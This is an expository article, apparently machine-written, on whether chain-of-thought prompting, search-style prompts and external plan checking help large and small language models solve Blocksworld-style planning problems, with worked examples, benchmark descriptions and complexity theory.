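# Chain-of-thought prompting for planning tasks: how much it helps large and small language models

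## Planning problems, written reasoning and how a plan is checked

Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers at Google described it in 2022, working mostly with arithmetic word problems and common-sense questions, where the final answer is a number or a short phrase. A planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of allowed actions, and its solution is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. A single impossible step makes the whole plan invalid. Researchers have since disagreed about whether written reasoning makes language models better planners, and about whether small models gain as much from it as large ones.

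### One problem in Blocksworld

The standard toy planning problem is Blocksworld, which dates from SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's 1971 program that moved blocks in response to typed English commands. Some blocks stand on a table, a hand can hold one at a time, and the task is to restack them into a required arrangement. In one three-block example, C starts on A, A and B are on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C.

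*Photo-Realistic Blocksworld Dataset* (Asai, 2018) gives the four Blocksworld actions in their usual form. A block is "clear" when nothing is on top of it and the hand is not holding it.

| Action | Must be true beforehand | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | x is clear, x is on the table, the hand is empty | the hand holds x | x is clear, x is on the table, the hand is empty |
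| Put down x | the hand holds x | x is on the table, x is clear, the hand is empty | the hand holds x |
| Stack x on y | the hand holds x, y is clear | x is on y, x is clear, the hand is empty | the hand holds x, y is clear |
| Unstack x from y | x is on y, x is clear, the hand is empty | the hand holds x, y is clear | x is on y, x is clear, the hand is empty |

The conditions in the second column are the action's preconditions, and the changes in the last two columns are its effects. Six actions solve the problem. To check them, one takes each action in order, looks up its preconditions in the current state and writes down the new state.

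| Step | Action | What it requires | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | | C on A; A and B on the table; B and C clear; hand empty |
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C on A, C clear, hand empty | Hand holds C; A and B on the table and clear |
| 2 | Put down C | Hand holds C | A, B and C on the table and clear; hand empty |
| 3 | Pick up B | B clear, B on the table, hand empty | Hand holds B; A and C on the table and clear |
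| 4 | Stack B on C | Hand holds B, C clear | B on C; A and C on the table; A and B clear; hand empty |
| 5 | Pick up A | A clear, A on the table, hand empty | Hand holds A; B on C; C on the table; B clear |
| 6 | Stack A on B | Hand holds A, B clear | A on B; B on C; C on the table; A clear; hand empty |

Every requirement in the third column appears in the state one row above, and the last state contains both parts of the goal. No shorter plan exists, because all three blocks have to move at least once (C only to get out of the way) and each move takes two actions.

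The instance is famous because the obvious approach, achieving the two parts of the goal one at a time, forces a planner to undo one part and restore it later. Suppose a planner tries to get A onto B first. It unstacks C, puts C down, picks up A and stacks A on B. Now B has to go onto C, but the precondition "B is clear" fails because A is on top of B. The planner then has to take A off, put it on the table, move B onto C and put A back, which makes ten actions in all. Starting with B on C is no better, because C is still on A and A ends up under two blocks. Planning researchers call this the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, who described it in the 1970s.

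Blocksworld has no dead ends, because the hand can always reverse its last move. Mistakes can be irreversible in other planning problems, such as Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, where a box pushed into the wrong corner cannot be moved out.

Finding some plan in Blocksworld is easy. As Asai points out, a planner can put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up, which takes a number of steps proportional to the number of blocks. In the three-block instance, this method produces the six-action plan. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard in general, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every case efficiently. But a model that fails to produce any working plan has not run into a hard search problem. It probably either did not use the simple method or made a mistake in state tracking, which means keeping a correct record of the situation after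 each action.

### What makes a plan correct

*Large Language Models for Planning* (Cao, Men and colleagues, 2025) defines a planning problem as a tuple $(S, A, T, s^{init}, S^{goal})$. $S$ is the set of possible states, $A$ is the set of actions, and $T$ is a function that gives the next state for each state and action. $s^{init}$ is the starting state, and $S^{goal}$ is the set of states that satisfy the goal. A solution is a sequence of actions $(a_0, \dots, a_{n-1})$ that leads from $s^{init}$ to a state in $S^{goal}$, with $s_{i+1} = T(s_i, a_i)$ at each step.

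Nobody wants to write out $S$ and $T$ by hand. Three blocks already allow 22 states, if one counts those in which the hand holds something, and five blocks allow 866. Planning researchers therefore describe a state by the facts that hold in it, and an action by three sets of facts: its preconditions, the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. In a state $s$, action $a$ is possible if $\mathrm{pre}(a) \subseteq s$, and it leads to

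$$T(s, a) = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a).$$

A plan is valid if every action is possible when it comes up and the final state contains all the goal facts.

Researchers proposed the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) in 1998 as a common standard for writing down planning problems. One file, the domain, lists the kinds of facts and the actions. A second file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal of one problem. The goal of the three-block instance is written `(and (on a b) (on b c))`, and the precondition of picking up a block is written `(and (clear ?x) (ontable ?x) (handempty))`, where `?x` stands for any block. A classical planner, a search program that uses no language model, takes the two files and looks for a plan.

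Because everything in PDDL is explicit, a program can also check a plan that came from somewhere else. The usual checker is VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox (2004) describe. They built it for the third International Planning Competition, a recurring contest between planning programs, where it checked several thousand entries. VAL follows the same steps as the six-row table above. It starts from the initial state, tests each action's preconditions in turn, and deletes and adds facts. After the last action, it compares the final state with the goal. If the plan is flawed, VAL reports what went wrong and can suggest repairs.

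The same program, VAL, now checks plans written by language models. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) fed its error reports back to GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, and their transcripts show the two basic ways a plan can fail. In one problem, GPT-4 began by unstacking a red block that had a yellow one on top of it. VAL reported that step 1 did not meet the precondition that the red block be clear. Several attempts later, every step in GPT-4's plan was possible, but the plan built the wrong tower, and VAL listed the goal conditions that the final state did not meet.

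That gives three separate questions to ask of a plan. Four attempts at the three-block instance show how the answers come apart:

| Plan | Is every step allowed? | Does it reach the goal? | Is it the shortest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up A, stack A on B, pick up B, stack B on C | No: C lies on A at step 1 | – | – |
| Unstack C, put down C, pick up A, stack A on B | Yes | No: B is not on C | – |
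| The same four, then unstack A, put down A, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B | Yes | Yes | No: ten actions |
| The six-action plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most studies of language models count a plan as correct if it passes the first two tests. Planning researchers call this satisficing planning. Optimal planning also requires the best plan, such as the shortest. Scores in most studies can therefore include plans that are longer than necessary. For example, Valmeekam and colleagues count a six-action plan from GPT-4 as a success although four actions would do. When the same group gave 50 volunteers one small Blocksworld problem each, 39 found a valid plan, and the other 11 all included a step that the rules forbid.

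A looser test called "delete relaxation" sometimes helps with diagnosis. The checker ignores everything that an action makes false, so a block stays clear even after another block is placed on it. In the three-block instance, a plan that stacks A on B, then picks up B and stacks it on C, would pass this test but fail the real one. A plan that passes only the looser test has the right sorts of actions but fails because of how they interfere.

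Models often answer in English, so a translation program has to turn "stack the orange block on top of the blue block" into PDDL before VAL can check it. If that program finds no plan in the reply, the reply is usually marked wrong. Automatic checking can therefore penalize a model for poor formatting rather than poor planning, and one would expect this to hurt small models more.

### The problem sets

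The most widely used set of test problems is *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022). It tests whether a model can produce and reason about short plans in Blocksworld and in Logistics, a domain where trucks carry packages within cities and airplanes carry them between cities. Only two of its eight kinds of task, finding a valid plan and finding an optimal one, are planning in the full sense. The others include judging whether a given plan would work and predicting what state it would lead to.

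PlanBench also contains obfuscated problems, which keep a problem's structure but replace its names. "Pick up" becomes "attack" and "the hand is empty" becomes "harmony", or every name becomes a random string. The new names make no difference to a classical planner, and Drew McDermott included such problems in the 1998 planning competition to check that the entrants were domain-independent. But they remove whatever help a language model gets from having read about blocks and hands.

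ACPBench Hard tests the component skills of planning. It grew out of *ACPBench* (2024), a set of seven reasoning tasks generated from PDDL. According to *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), the hard version has eight subtasks with 130 questions each, including identifying which actions are possible now, predicting the state after an action, determining whether a state is reachable, and choosing the next action. None of them requires a model to find a whole plan from scratch, so a good result is evidence of these skills but only indirect evidence that the model can plan.

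The International Planning Competition problems test planning at the scale on which classical planners compete. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the competition's 2023 Learning Track, so that none could have appeared in a model's training data. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, while the competition-style ones go up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. Success rates on the two sets are therefore not comparable, even if both are labelled "Blocksworld".

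### Large models and small ones

The size of a language model is its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. A model has open weights if its developer has published those values, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it.

A frontier model is one of the strongest models available from the leading laboratories at the time of a study, so the label goes out of date quickly. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023. Corrêa and colleagues used the term for DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model of each family when they ran their experiments. Studies from 2026 also use Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and by December 2026 the laboratories had released stronger models than any of these. Most frontier models have closed weights, and their makers seldom disclose how large they are.

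A small open-weight model has published weights and up to roughly 30 billion parameters. Common examples in 2026 are Alibaba's Qwen3.5 series (0.8 to 27 billion parameters) and its successor Qwen3.8 27B, Google's Gemma 4 models (up to 31 billion), IBM's Granite 3.3 (2 or 8 billion), and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The largest of these models has more than thirty times as many parameters as the smallest, and the two may respond differently to the same prompt.

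Large open-weight models are the published models above that line, such as Qwen3.5 397B, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, needs over 1,000 GiB of graphics-card memory, so few people can run it at home even though its weights are open. It differs from the small models in size rather than openness, and Corrêa and colleagues also count it as a frontier model, so it belongs to both classes.

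### Asking for steps, and training a model to write them

Direct prompting means asking a model for only the plan. A typical direct prompt from Valmeekam and colleagues describes the four Blocksworld actions and their restrictions in English, states the starting position and the goal, and ends with "Just give the actions in the plan." A direct prompt is zero-shot if it contains no solved examples and few-shot if it contains some. Each example shows a problem and its finished plan, without the reasoning that connects them.

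Chain-of-thought prompting adds reasoning steps between the question and the answer in each example. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote these steps in ordinary language. Eight such examples were usually enough, and the model needed no retraining, though the gains appeared only in the larger models of the day. One of their examples was a small plan, in which a robot has to fetch something that isn't a fruit, reasons that an energy bar will do, and lists what to find, pick up and put down. For the three-block instance, a chain of thought might contain roughly the contents of the last two columns of the step-by-step table.

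Chain-of-thought prompting, by definition, puts the reasoning steps before the answer. When Wei and colleagues had the model give its reasoning after the answer, it did about as well on arithmetic problems as with no reasoning. The same happened when it wrote a row of dots, as long as the equation it needed, before answering. In that setting, the model had to have the written steps available when it produced the answer, so the benefit didn't come from calling up relevant knowledge or from extra text alone.

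Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, showed that chain-of-thought prompting does not strictly need examples. They added "Let's think step by step" to the question, then sent the model's response back to it with a second prompt asking for the final answer. This technique, called zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting, performed worse than carefully written examples, but it takes no work from the person asking, and the same phrase can be used for any task. Few-shot examples can also show the model a method, such as putting all blocks on the table first, whereas with the phrase alone the model has to come up with its own.

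Built-in reasoning, or thinking mode, resembles chain-of-thought prompting in that the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The user doesn't have to ask for this, because the developer trained the model to do it, usually by rewarding it for reaching correct final answers over many problems. The reasoning is also far longer than the examples in the 2022 prompts of Wei and colleagues, which ran to a few sentences. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its full allowance of 65,536 reasoning tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) on a single planning problem.

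A prompt and a trained thinking mode are therefore different interventions, and an experiment on one does not establish the effect of the other. A prompt changes only the input, so if a chain-of-thought prompt raises the share of valid plans, the model could already produce useful steps. Training changes the model's parameters, so a gain may come from new habits, such as checking a step or abandoning a bad line of reasoning, that no prompt would have produced in the earlier version. A model with thinking switched off has still been trained with written reasoning and now has to answer without it, which could make it a weaker or stronger baseline than a model without such training.

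Some experiments combine worked examples with an active thinking mode. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* does this in its "CoT" (chain of thought) condition, so comparing that condition with direct prompting cannot by itself show how much the examples contributed to any gain.

Researchers turn reasoning off in several ways, and the off setting does not always work. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) set Gemini 2.5's reasoning budget to zero tokens and gave GPT-OSS 20B a prompt that already contained an empty reasoning passage, so that the model went straight to its answer. Olmo 3 7B Think, a small open-weight model, has no off setting. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), the "non-thinking" setting for one DeepSeek model only stopped the researchers' software from counting the reasoning, which the model still produced.

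*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports token counts that show how often a model's behaviour doesn't match its reasoning setting. Qwen3 14B used 480 tokens with reasoning off and 737 with it on, because the company hosting the model applied reasoning regardless of the request. Claude Opus 4.7 used 6 tokens with either setting, so it did no reasoning even with reasoning on. Neither pair of token counts therefore compares a model that reasons with the same model answering directly.

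A model may also skip its reasoning when the task looks easy. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026), one model, given examples of a task without a description of it, reasoned in 1% of its replies after one example, 24% after two and 79% after four. The same study has a cleaner comparison for Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers ran with and without reasoning, using identical prompts and the same effort setting. It produced no reasoning tokens in the run without reasoning. Any result about thinking mode depends on checking whether the model reasoned, which a study that reports only the setting does not show.

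## How chain-of-thought prompts for planning are written

To produce a valid plan, a model must keep track of the state and have some method for deciding what to do next. If the method does not lead straight to the goal, the model must also search by trying an option, detecting that it fails, and trying another. Chain-of-thought prompts for planning differ mainly in which of these tasks they make easier and in how much work a person has to do beforehand.

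Like a direct prompt, each chain-of-thought prompt contains the rules, a starting position and a goal. In the three-block instance, C starts on A, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C.

### From a bare instruction to a recipe

The most general prompt just adds "Let's think step by step" to the problem and leaves it to the model how to proceed and how much to write down. A reply might run:

> A has to go on B, but C is in the way. I take C off A and put it on the table. Then I pick up A and stack it on B. Now B has to go on C, so I pick up B and stack it on C.

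The plan in this reply runs into the Sussman anomaly and then breaks a rule, because the model picks up B while A is on top of it. The instruction takes no labour and uses few tokens, but it does not reliably reduce any of the three burdens.

The state-tracking prompt of Valmeekam and colleagues explains what makes a plan correct and then gives one solved example. Each action in the example comes with the state before it, the reason why it is allowed, and the state after it. For the first action in the three-block instance, a model imitating this format would write something like:

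> State: C is on A. A and B are on the table. B and C are clear. The hand is empty.
> Action: unstack C from A.
> This is allowed because C is on A, C is clear and the hand is empty.
> New state: the hand holds C. A and B are on the table and clear.

The entry for the next action begins by copying the new state. A six-action plan therefore contains thirteen descriptions of the whole state, two per action and one at the end, and each description gets longer as the number of blocks grows. This repetition means the model never has to reconstruct the current state from a list of past actions. It can look up an action's preconditions in the latest description, and it only has to change a few facts to write the next one.

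Software can write these notes. In Valmeekam and colleagues' pipeline, a planner solves the example problem, a program adds the states and reasons, and a translator turns the result into English. Only the translator is specific to the domain. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) uses a version with two examples and points out that such a prompt could precede any PDDL problem.

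The format doesn't help a model choose actions, though. A model could fill it in perfectly and still stack A on B too early. The example also doesn't show what to do when a precondition fails, because every check in it succeeds.

A more specific prompt by Stechly and colleagues demonstrates the simple method of putting every block on the table first. In the three-block instance, the reasoning might be:

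> First I put every block on the table. A has C on it, so I come back to A later. B is already on the table. C is clear, so I unstack it and put it down, which clears A.
> A must go on B and B on C, but C does not have to go on anything, so C is the base.
> I stack B on C, then A on B.

The model then copies out the six actions. With this recipe it never has to compare options, so it doesn't need to search or devise its own method. State tracking is also easier, because after the first phase every block is on the table and clear.

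Such a prompt requires someone to know a method that works throughout the domain and write it out as worked reasoning. Blocksworld has an easy method, but nobody knows a comparably easy one for Sokoban. Anyone who can write the prompt could also write a short program that solves the same problems without a language model, so the prompt is most interesting as a test of whether a model can learn a procedure from examples.

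The recipe can also produce needlessly long plans. Stechly and colleagues say its plans are at most twice as long as the shortest plan, but that holds only if the planner leaves correctly placed blocks alone, and their prompt takes every tower apart. Suppose A is on B, B is on C, D is on the table, and the goal is just to have D on A. Two actions are enough, but the recipe uses six.

Their "stacking prompt" covers a single class of problems, in which every block starts on the table and the goal is one tower. The three-block instance does not qualify, because C starts on A. If C were on the table, the reasoning could be as short as this:

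> C does not have to go on anything, so it is the base. I pick up B and stack it on C. I pick up A and stack it on B.

Almost no state tracking remains, since no block is ever in the way of another. The same reasoning fails at the third action in the original instance. The model can put B on C, but it cannot then pick up A, because C and B are on top of it.

The study's narrowest prompt is for towers whose letters run alphabetically from top to bottom, such as A on B on C. The model can then produce the plan by going backwards through the alphabet.

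Narrowing a prompt in this way moves work from the model to the prompt writer, who needs a new prompt for every class of problems and has to know which class a given problem belongs to. Stechly and colleagues distinguish the problems on which the writer would expect a demonstrated procedure to work from those on which the prompt actually raises the success rate. In their tests, the most general prompts helped least.

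### Prompts that show a search

All the worked examples above run straight from the start to the goal. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (AoT; Sel, Al-Tawaha and colleagues, 2023) also includes wrong turns in its examples. Each example consists of a problem, a search and a solution. The search lists possible next steps, follows a promising one, and returns to an earlier point if that step leads nowhere. The model imitates this and carries out its whole search within one reply.

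Algorithm of Thoughts (AoT) was developed on the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers by arithmetic to get 24. The worked example for 8, 6, 4 and 4 tries several first operations. After 8 − 6 = 2, it rejects a few continuations before finding 4 + 2 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24. The researchers made the examples by solving puzzles themselves and writing down every step they tried. They then chose some of these records at random and put them into a uniform format.

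For the three-block instance, a search of this kind might look like this:

> 1. Pick up A. This is not allowed because C is on A. Go back to the start.
> 2. Unstack C from A.
> 2.1. Stack C on B. This covers B, which still has to move. Go back to 2.
> 2.2. Put C on the table.
> 2.2.1. Pick up A and stack it on B. Now B cannot go on C. Go back to 2.2.
> 2.2.2. Pick up B and stack it on C. Then pick up A and stack it on B. This reaches the goal.

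The example shows the model what to do when a step fails, which the state-tracking prompt does not. It also makes a fixed recipe unnecessary, because the model can recover from a bad choice. But searching makes state tracking harder. To go "back to 2.2", the model has to work out where the blocks were at that point, and it has to leave all the abandoned steps out of the final plan.

When Sel and colleagues used examples with shorter or longer searches, GPT-4's searches also became shorter or longer. With the standard examples, GPT-4 ran out of tokens before reaching a solution in 9% of the puzzles, and in 3% it found a solution but kept searching. An AoT prompt and its reply averaged about 6,450 tokens per puzzle, compared with about 470 for chain-of-thought prompting.

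Sel, Jia and Jin (2025) tested AoT on planning problems in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* and found that models often lost track of the state mid-search, so their descriptions of the blocks no longer matched the actions they had written. The revised method, AoT+, makes two changes.

One change is that the model regularly restates the current situation under a numbered label. The label 2.2.1, for instance, stands for the first option tried at the third decision, after the second option at each of the first two. Returning to an earlier point then only requires finding the right line:

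> State 2.2: A, B and C on the table.
> 2.2.1. Pick up A and stack it on B. Now B cannot go on C. Back to state 2.2.
> 2.2.2. Pick up B and stack it on C.
> State 2.2.2: B on C on the table, A on the table.

Sel and colleagues compare this to memoization, in which a program stores the result of a calculation to avoid repeating it. The method resembles the state-tracking prompt but uses much less text, because the model briefly records the state every few actions instead of spelling out every fact twice per action.

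The other change is that the examples no longer need a human author. Sel and colleagues start with one successful attempt at a problem and four failed ones. They take a random number of steps from the successful attempt, insert random stretches from the failed ones, with jumps between them, and always end with the steps that reach the goal. A program can do this without anyone having to explain why a step looked promising.

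The random searches worked about as well as the human ones, and restating the states accounted for nearly all of AoT+'s advantage over AoT. To test whether restating prevents errors, the researchers had Llama 3.1 70B, a large open-weight model, solve 200 Logistics problems with both methods. They compared the states the model described with those its actions would have produced, and found far fewer mismatches with AoT+.

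The Blocksworld prompt in the appendix of the AoT+ paper differs from this description. It restates the state after every couple of actions, but without the numbered labels, and its examples contain human-written comments and no random steps. Only two of the six examples backtrack, both right after an illegal action. Five of the six put every block on the table before building anything, which is the method shown in Stechly and colleagues' domain-specific prompt. A model that does better with this prompt than with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting may be benefiting from that method, the restated states or the backtracking, and the comparison can't show which.

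### Calling the model many times

AoT and AoT+ need only one reply per planning problem. Self-consistency, a simple alternative, has the model answer the same chain-of-thought prompt several times and takes the most common final answer. It needs no extra human work, but token use rises in proportion to the number of replies. It can correct occasional mistakes, but the model still has to track the state and find a method in every reply.

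Voting also works poorly for planning. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Tree of Thoughts* that the most frequent answer is a useful guide only if there are few possible answers. If a problem requires taking apart two towers, a model can begin with either one, and the two valid plans count as different answers. Stechly and colleagues tried self-consistency with five replies per Blocksworld problem. For most problems, all five replies were different, so they had to pick one at random.

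Voting can miss correct answers among a model's replies. Yao and colleagues sampled 100 chain-of-thought replies from GPT-4 for each Game of 24 puzzle. At least one reply was correct for 49% of the puzzles, but the most common answer was correct for only 9%.

In Tree of Thoughts, a method proposed by Yao and colleagues, an ordinary program runs the search. The model suggests possible next steps and rates how promising each resulting position is. The program stores the positions, selects which ones to pursue, and goes back when a branch fails. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this kind of outside control program a "harness".

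In the Game of 24, each step is one arithmetic operation. GPT-4 rates every position three times as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and the program keeps the five best positions after each step. GPT-4 solved 74% of the puzzles this way, compared with 4% with a single chain-of-thought reply. In the three-block instance, the program would store the state after C goes on the table, so GPT-4 would not need to keep track of it while exploring what happens if A goes on B first.

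Tree of Thoughts reduces the searching and much of the state tracking that the model has to do, but it takes more computation. In the *Algorithm of Thoughts* (AoT) experiments (Sel et al.), it used about 109 calls and 5,500 generated tokens per puzzle, while AoT used one call and about 1,000 generated tokens. Someone also has to decide what counts as a step, write the prompts for suggesting and judging steps, and program the search.

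The model's judgments can also be wrong. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) report that GPT-4's criticisms were often far off in their experiments on the Game of 24. In their view, only an outside check can guarantee that a solution is correct, and for this puzzle that check is simple arithmetic.

### Checking by an outside program

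In LLM-Modulo, the approach that Kambhampati and colleagues recommend, the model proposes a complete plan, and one or more outside programs, called critics, check it. If the plan fails, a controller turns the criticism into a new prompt, and the model tries again. The feedback can be a rejection with no explanation, a single error or a list of all errors, and some critics can also suggest a repair.

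For PDDL problems, the critic can be VAL, and Valmeekam and colleagues fed its error reports back to GPT-4. LLM-Modulo doesn't require the model to write out any reasoning, so it is an alternative to chain-of-thought prompting, though the two can be combined.

The checker, rather than the model, tracks the state to decide whether a plan is valid. Any plan the loop returns is correct according to the PDDL description, but the loop may end without one because the model still has to come up with a correct plan. Valmeekam and colleagues tested this on 50 Blocksworld problems that GPT-4 had failed with a direct prompt, allowing up to 15 rounds of feedback. GPT-4 solved 41 of them, after 3.7 rounds on average. On an obfuscated version of Blocksworld, it solved only 5 of 50.

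Kambhampati and colleagues want people to contribute only outside the planning loop. Experts help write the domain description once, and users may have to clarify an individual problem, but nobody corrects the plans by hand. The researchers consider prompting a model with manual corrections too laborious, and the person may end up doing the planning without noticing.

Anyone with a complete PDDL description can run a classical planner, which Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge can be orders of magnitude more efficient where it applies. They argue for using LLM-Modulo on problems that do not fit a planner's formal language. In a travel-planning test, for example, they used separate critics for constraints such as the budget and the variety of attractions, and language models could write many of these critics.

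Sel and colleagues counted how many tokens GPT-4 used per Blocksworld problem with each approach:

| Method | Input tokens | Output tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 583 | 67 | 651 |
| AoT | 1,563 | 367 | 1,930 |
| AoT+ | 1,755 | 313 | 2,068 |
| LLM-Modulo | 5,956 | 497 | 6,453 |

AoT+ uses about three times as many tokens as chain-of-thought prompting, and LLM-Modulo uses about three times as many as AoT+. Most of LLM-Modulo's extra tokens are input, because it sends the problem to the model again with every round of feedback. It uses only about 60% more output tokens than AoT+. Its runs also took more than six times as long on average, though Sel and colleagues caution that network delays can affect this figure.

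The chain-of-thought average of 67 tokens per reply is probably too low to represent the method in general. A reply of that length has room for a short plan and perhaps a sentence or two of reasoning, but not for thirteen descriptions of the state. A state-tracking prompt would use far more tokens, and could use nearly as many as AoT+ or even more.

Logistics problems have longer plans, and the methods differ more in token use. Chain-of-thought prompting used about 1,205 tokens per problem and LLM-Modulo about 23,015. The paper gives a total of 5,606 for AoT+, but its input and output counts add up to 4,606.

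These counts come from GPT-4, which had no built-in reasoning. Models that do have it often search without examples in the prompt. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) quotes reasoning from OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in which the models go back to earlier points and try again. The paper suggests that the developers may have included examples of search in the training data. If so, users no longer have to supply the kind of wrong turns that Sel and colleagues wrote into their prompts, because the models have already seen them in training.

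## What theory predicts about writing out the steps

Writing out the steps gives the model no new information, since the rules, the starting position and the goal are all in the prompt. Theorists attribute the benefit to how a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, computes. Text passes through a fixed number of layers, 28 in Qwen2.5 7B and 64 in Qwen2.5 32B. Each layer does many calculations in parallel, but a calculation that needs the result of another can only happen in a later layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps the model can take before it outputs a token. A longer prompt adds parallel work but no layers. Once the model has written a token, though, it reads that token as input and runs through all the layers again, so the next calculation can start from a result it has already written.

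Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on a problem like tracking a ball under one of five cups through a long list of shuffles. The models that had to answer at once mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing. Those that wrote down the arrangement after each shuffle learned the task.

### The theorems and their conditions

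Proofs in this area compare transformers with circuits built from simple logic gates. The class $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the input, including gates that take a majority vote. $\mathsf{NC}^1$ allows the number of layers to grow slowly with the input. Most complexity theorists believe $\mathsf{NC}^1$ is larger, and several of the theorems have to assume this.

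Under that assumption, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved a limit on transformers in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*. For any number of layers and any polynomial limit on width, there is a problem size at which no such transformer can directly evaluate arithmetic expressions or solve systems of linear equations. The proof assumes that the network stores numbers with a precision that grows only logarithmically with the input. With written steps, a transformer with five layers and a fixed width can evaluate expressions of any length. The paper extends this result to dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by working through smaller ones in order.

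How much the steps add depends on how many there are. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, give these results for an input of *n* tokens:

| Length of the chain | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| No chain | At most $\mathsf{TC}^0$ |
| Proportional to log *n* | At most the problems that need memory proportional to log *n*, a small extension |
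| Proportional to *n* | At least everything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do |
| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly P, the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time |

The upper limits hold for ordinary transformers. The constructions behind the last two rows need an idealised form of attention and a small change to the architecture.

Li and colleagues assume fixed precision instead, which is closer to the 16- or 32-bit numbers of real models. Without a chain, or with one of logarithmic length, such a transformer cannot even tell whether a long string contains an even number of ones. With *T* written steps, it can simulate any circuit of *T* gates, because each token can record the output of one gate. This also fits Wei and colleagues' experiment in which a model wrote dots before answering, since a dot gives the model another pass through its layers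 but records no result.

These results concern what a model could compute with some setting of its parameters. Feng and colleagues leave open how a prompt triggers a useful chain of thought, how well models generalise from worked examples, and what role size plays. Their five-layer construction gives no reason to expect a small model to gain less than a large one.

Size matters when a model answers directly, because larger models usually have more layers. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers without a chain on problems similar to the cup game, and those with more layers handled longer inputs before their accuracy collapsed. The same paper proves that for any transformer, however it was trained, replacing the chain with text that doesn't depend on the chain's content limits accuracy to what a circuit of fixed depth could reach.

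These theoretical results concern inputs that grow without bound. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) calculated that one proven limit would not start to bind for Qwen2.5 7B until the prompt reached about $10^{10^{34}}$ tokens. The predicted pattern nevertheless appeared at ordinary lengths. On grade-school arithmetic problems, chain-of-thought prompting raised the 7B model's score from 23% to 91% and Qwen2.5 32B's score from 40% to 94%. On two sets of multiple-choice questions that mostly need knowledge, neither model gained more than 5 percentage points. The larger model gained less on arithmetic because it could already solve more problems without writing out the steps.

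### How hard planning is

Planning means finding a path through a graph whose nodes are states and whose links are actions. If the prompt listed the whole graph, a chain of moderate length would be enough, since Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a quadratic number of steps can decide whether one node leads to another. But a planning problem only describes the graph, and a problem with ten blocks has more than 100 million states.

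Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which makes it among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. This holds even if each action has at most two preconditions and two effects. A program can solve the problem in little memory by trying each possible state halfway along the plan and testing each half in the same way. But this search can take exponential time, and the shortest plan itself can be exponentially long.

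Blocksworld is far easier. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, confirm that the method of putting every block on the table needs at most two moves per block, or four of the actions used here. They trace the difficulty of finding shortest plans to what they call deadlocks, rather than to the Sussman anomaly, which a simple procedure of theirs solves in the minimum number of moves. Suppose A is on C and D is on E, and the goal is to have A on E and D on C. Each upper block is in the other's way, so one of them has to go on the table first. When many deadlocks overlap, moving one block may resolve several, and finding the smallest set of such moves is NP-hard.

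Combined with the theorem about polynomial chains, these results show how far written reasoning could go in principle:

| Task | Difficulty | Chain that could solve every case |
|---|---|---|
| Find a valid Blocksworld plan | Fast method known | Short: grows in proportion to the number of blocks, or to its square if each step repeats the full state |
| Find a shortest Blocksworld plan | NP-hard | No chain of polynomial length, unless P = NP |
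| Decide whether a plan exists in an arbitrary domain | PSPACE-complete | No chain of polynomial length, unless P = PSPACE |

The last two rows describe worst cases, but with five blocks, a model could find a shortest plan by trying a modest number of options.

The theorems about answering directly apply less neatly to planning, because a plan is a sequence of tokens. A model that writes 100 actions runs all its layers at least 100 times, and it reads each action before choosing the next. In principle, that should be enough to produce valid Blocksworld plans. A block is clear if it was clear at the start or an action cleared it, and no later action covered it. A transformer can check this for all blocks in parallel. The method of first putting every block on the table needs only facts of this kind to pick the next action. Writing out the state would then make planning easier and more reliable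 for a model, but it wouldn't be strictly necessary.

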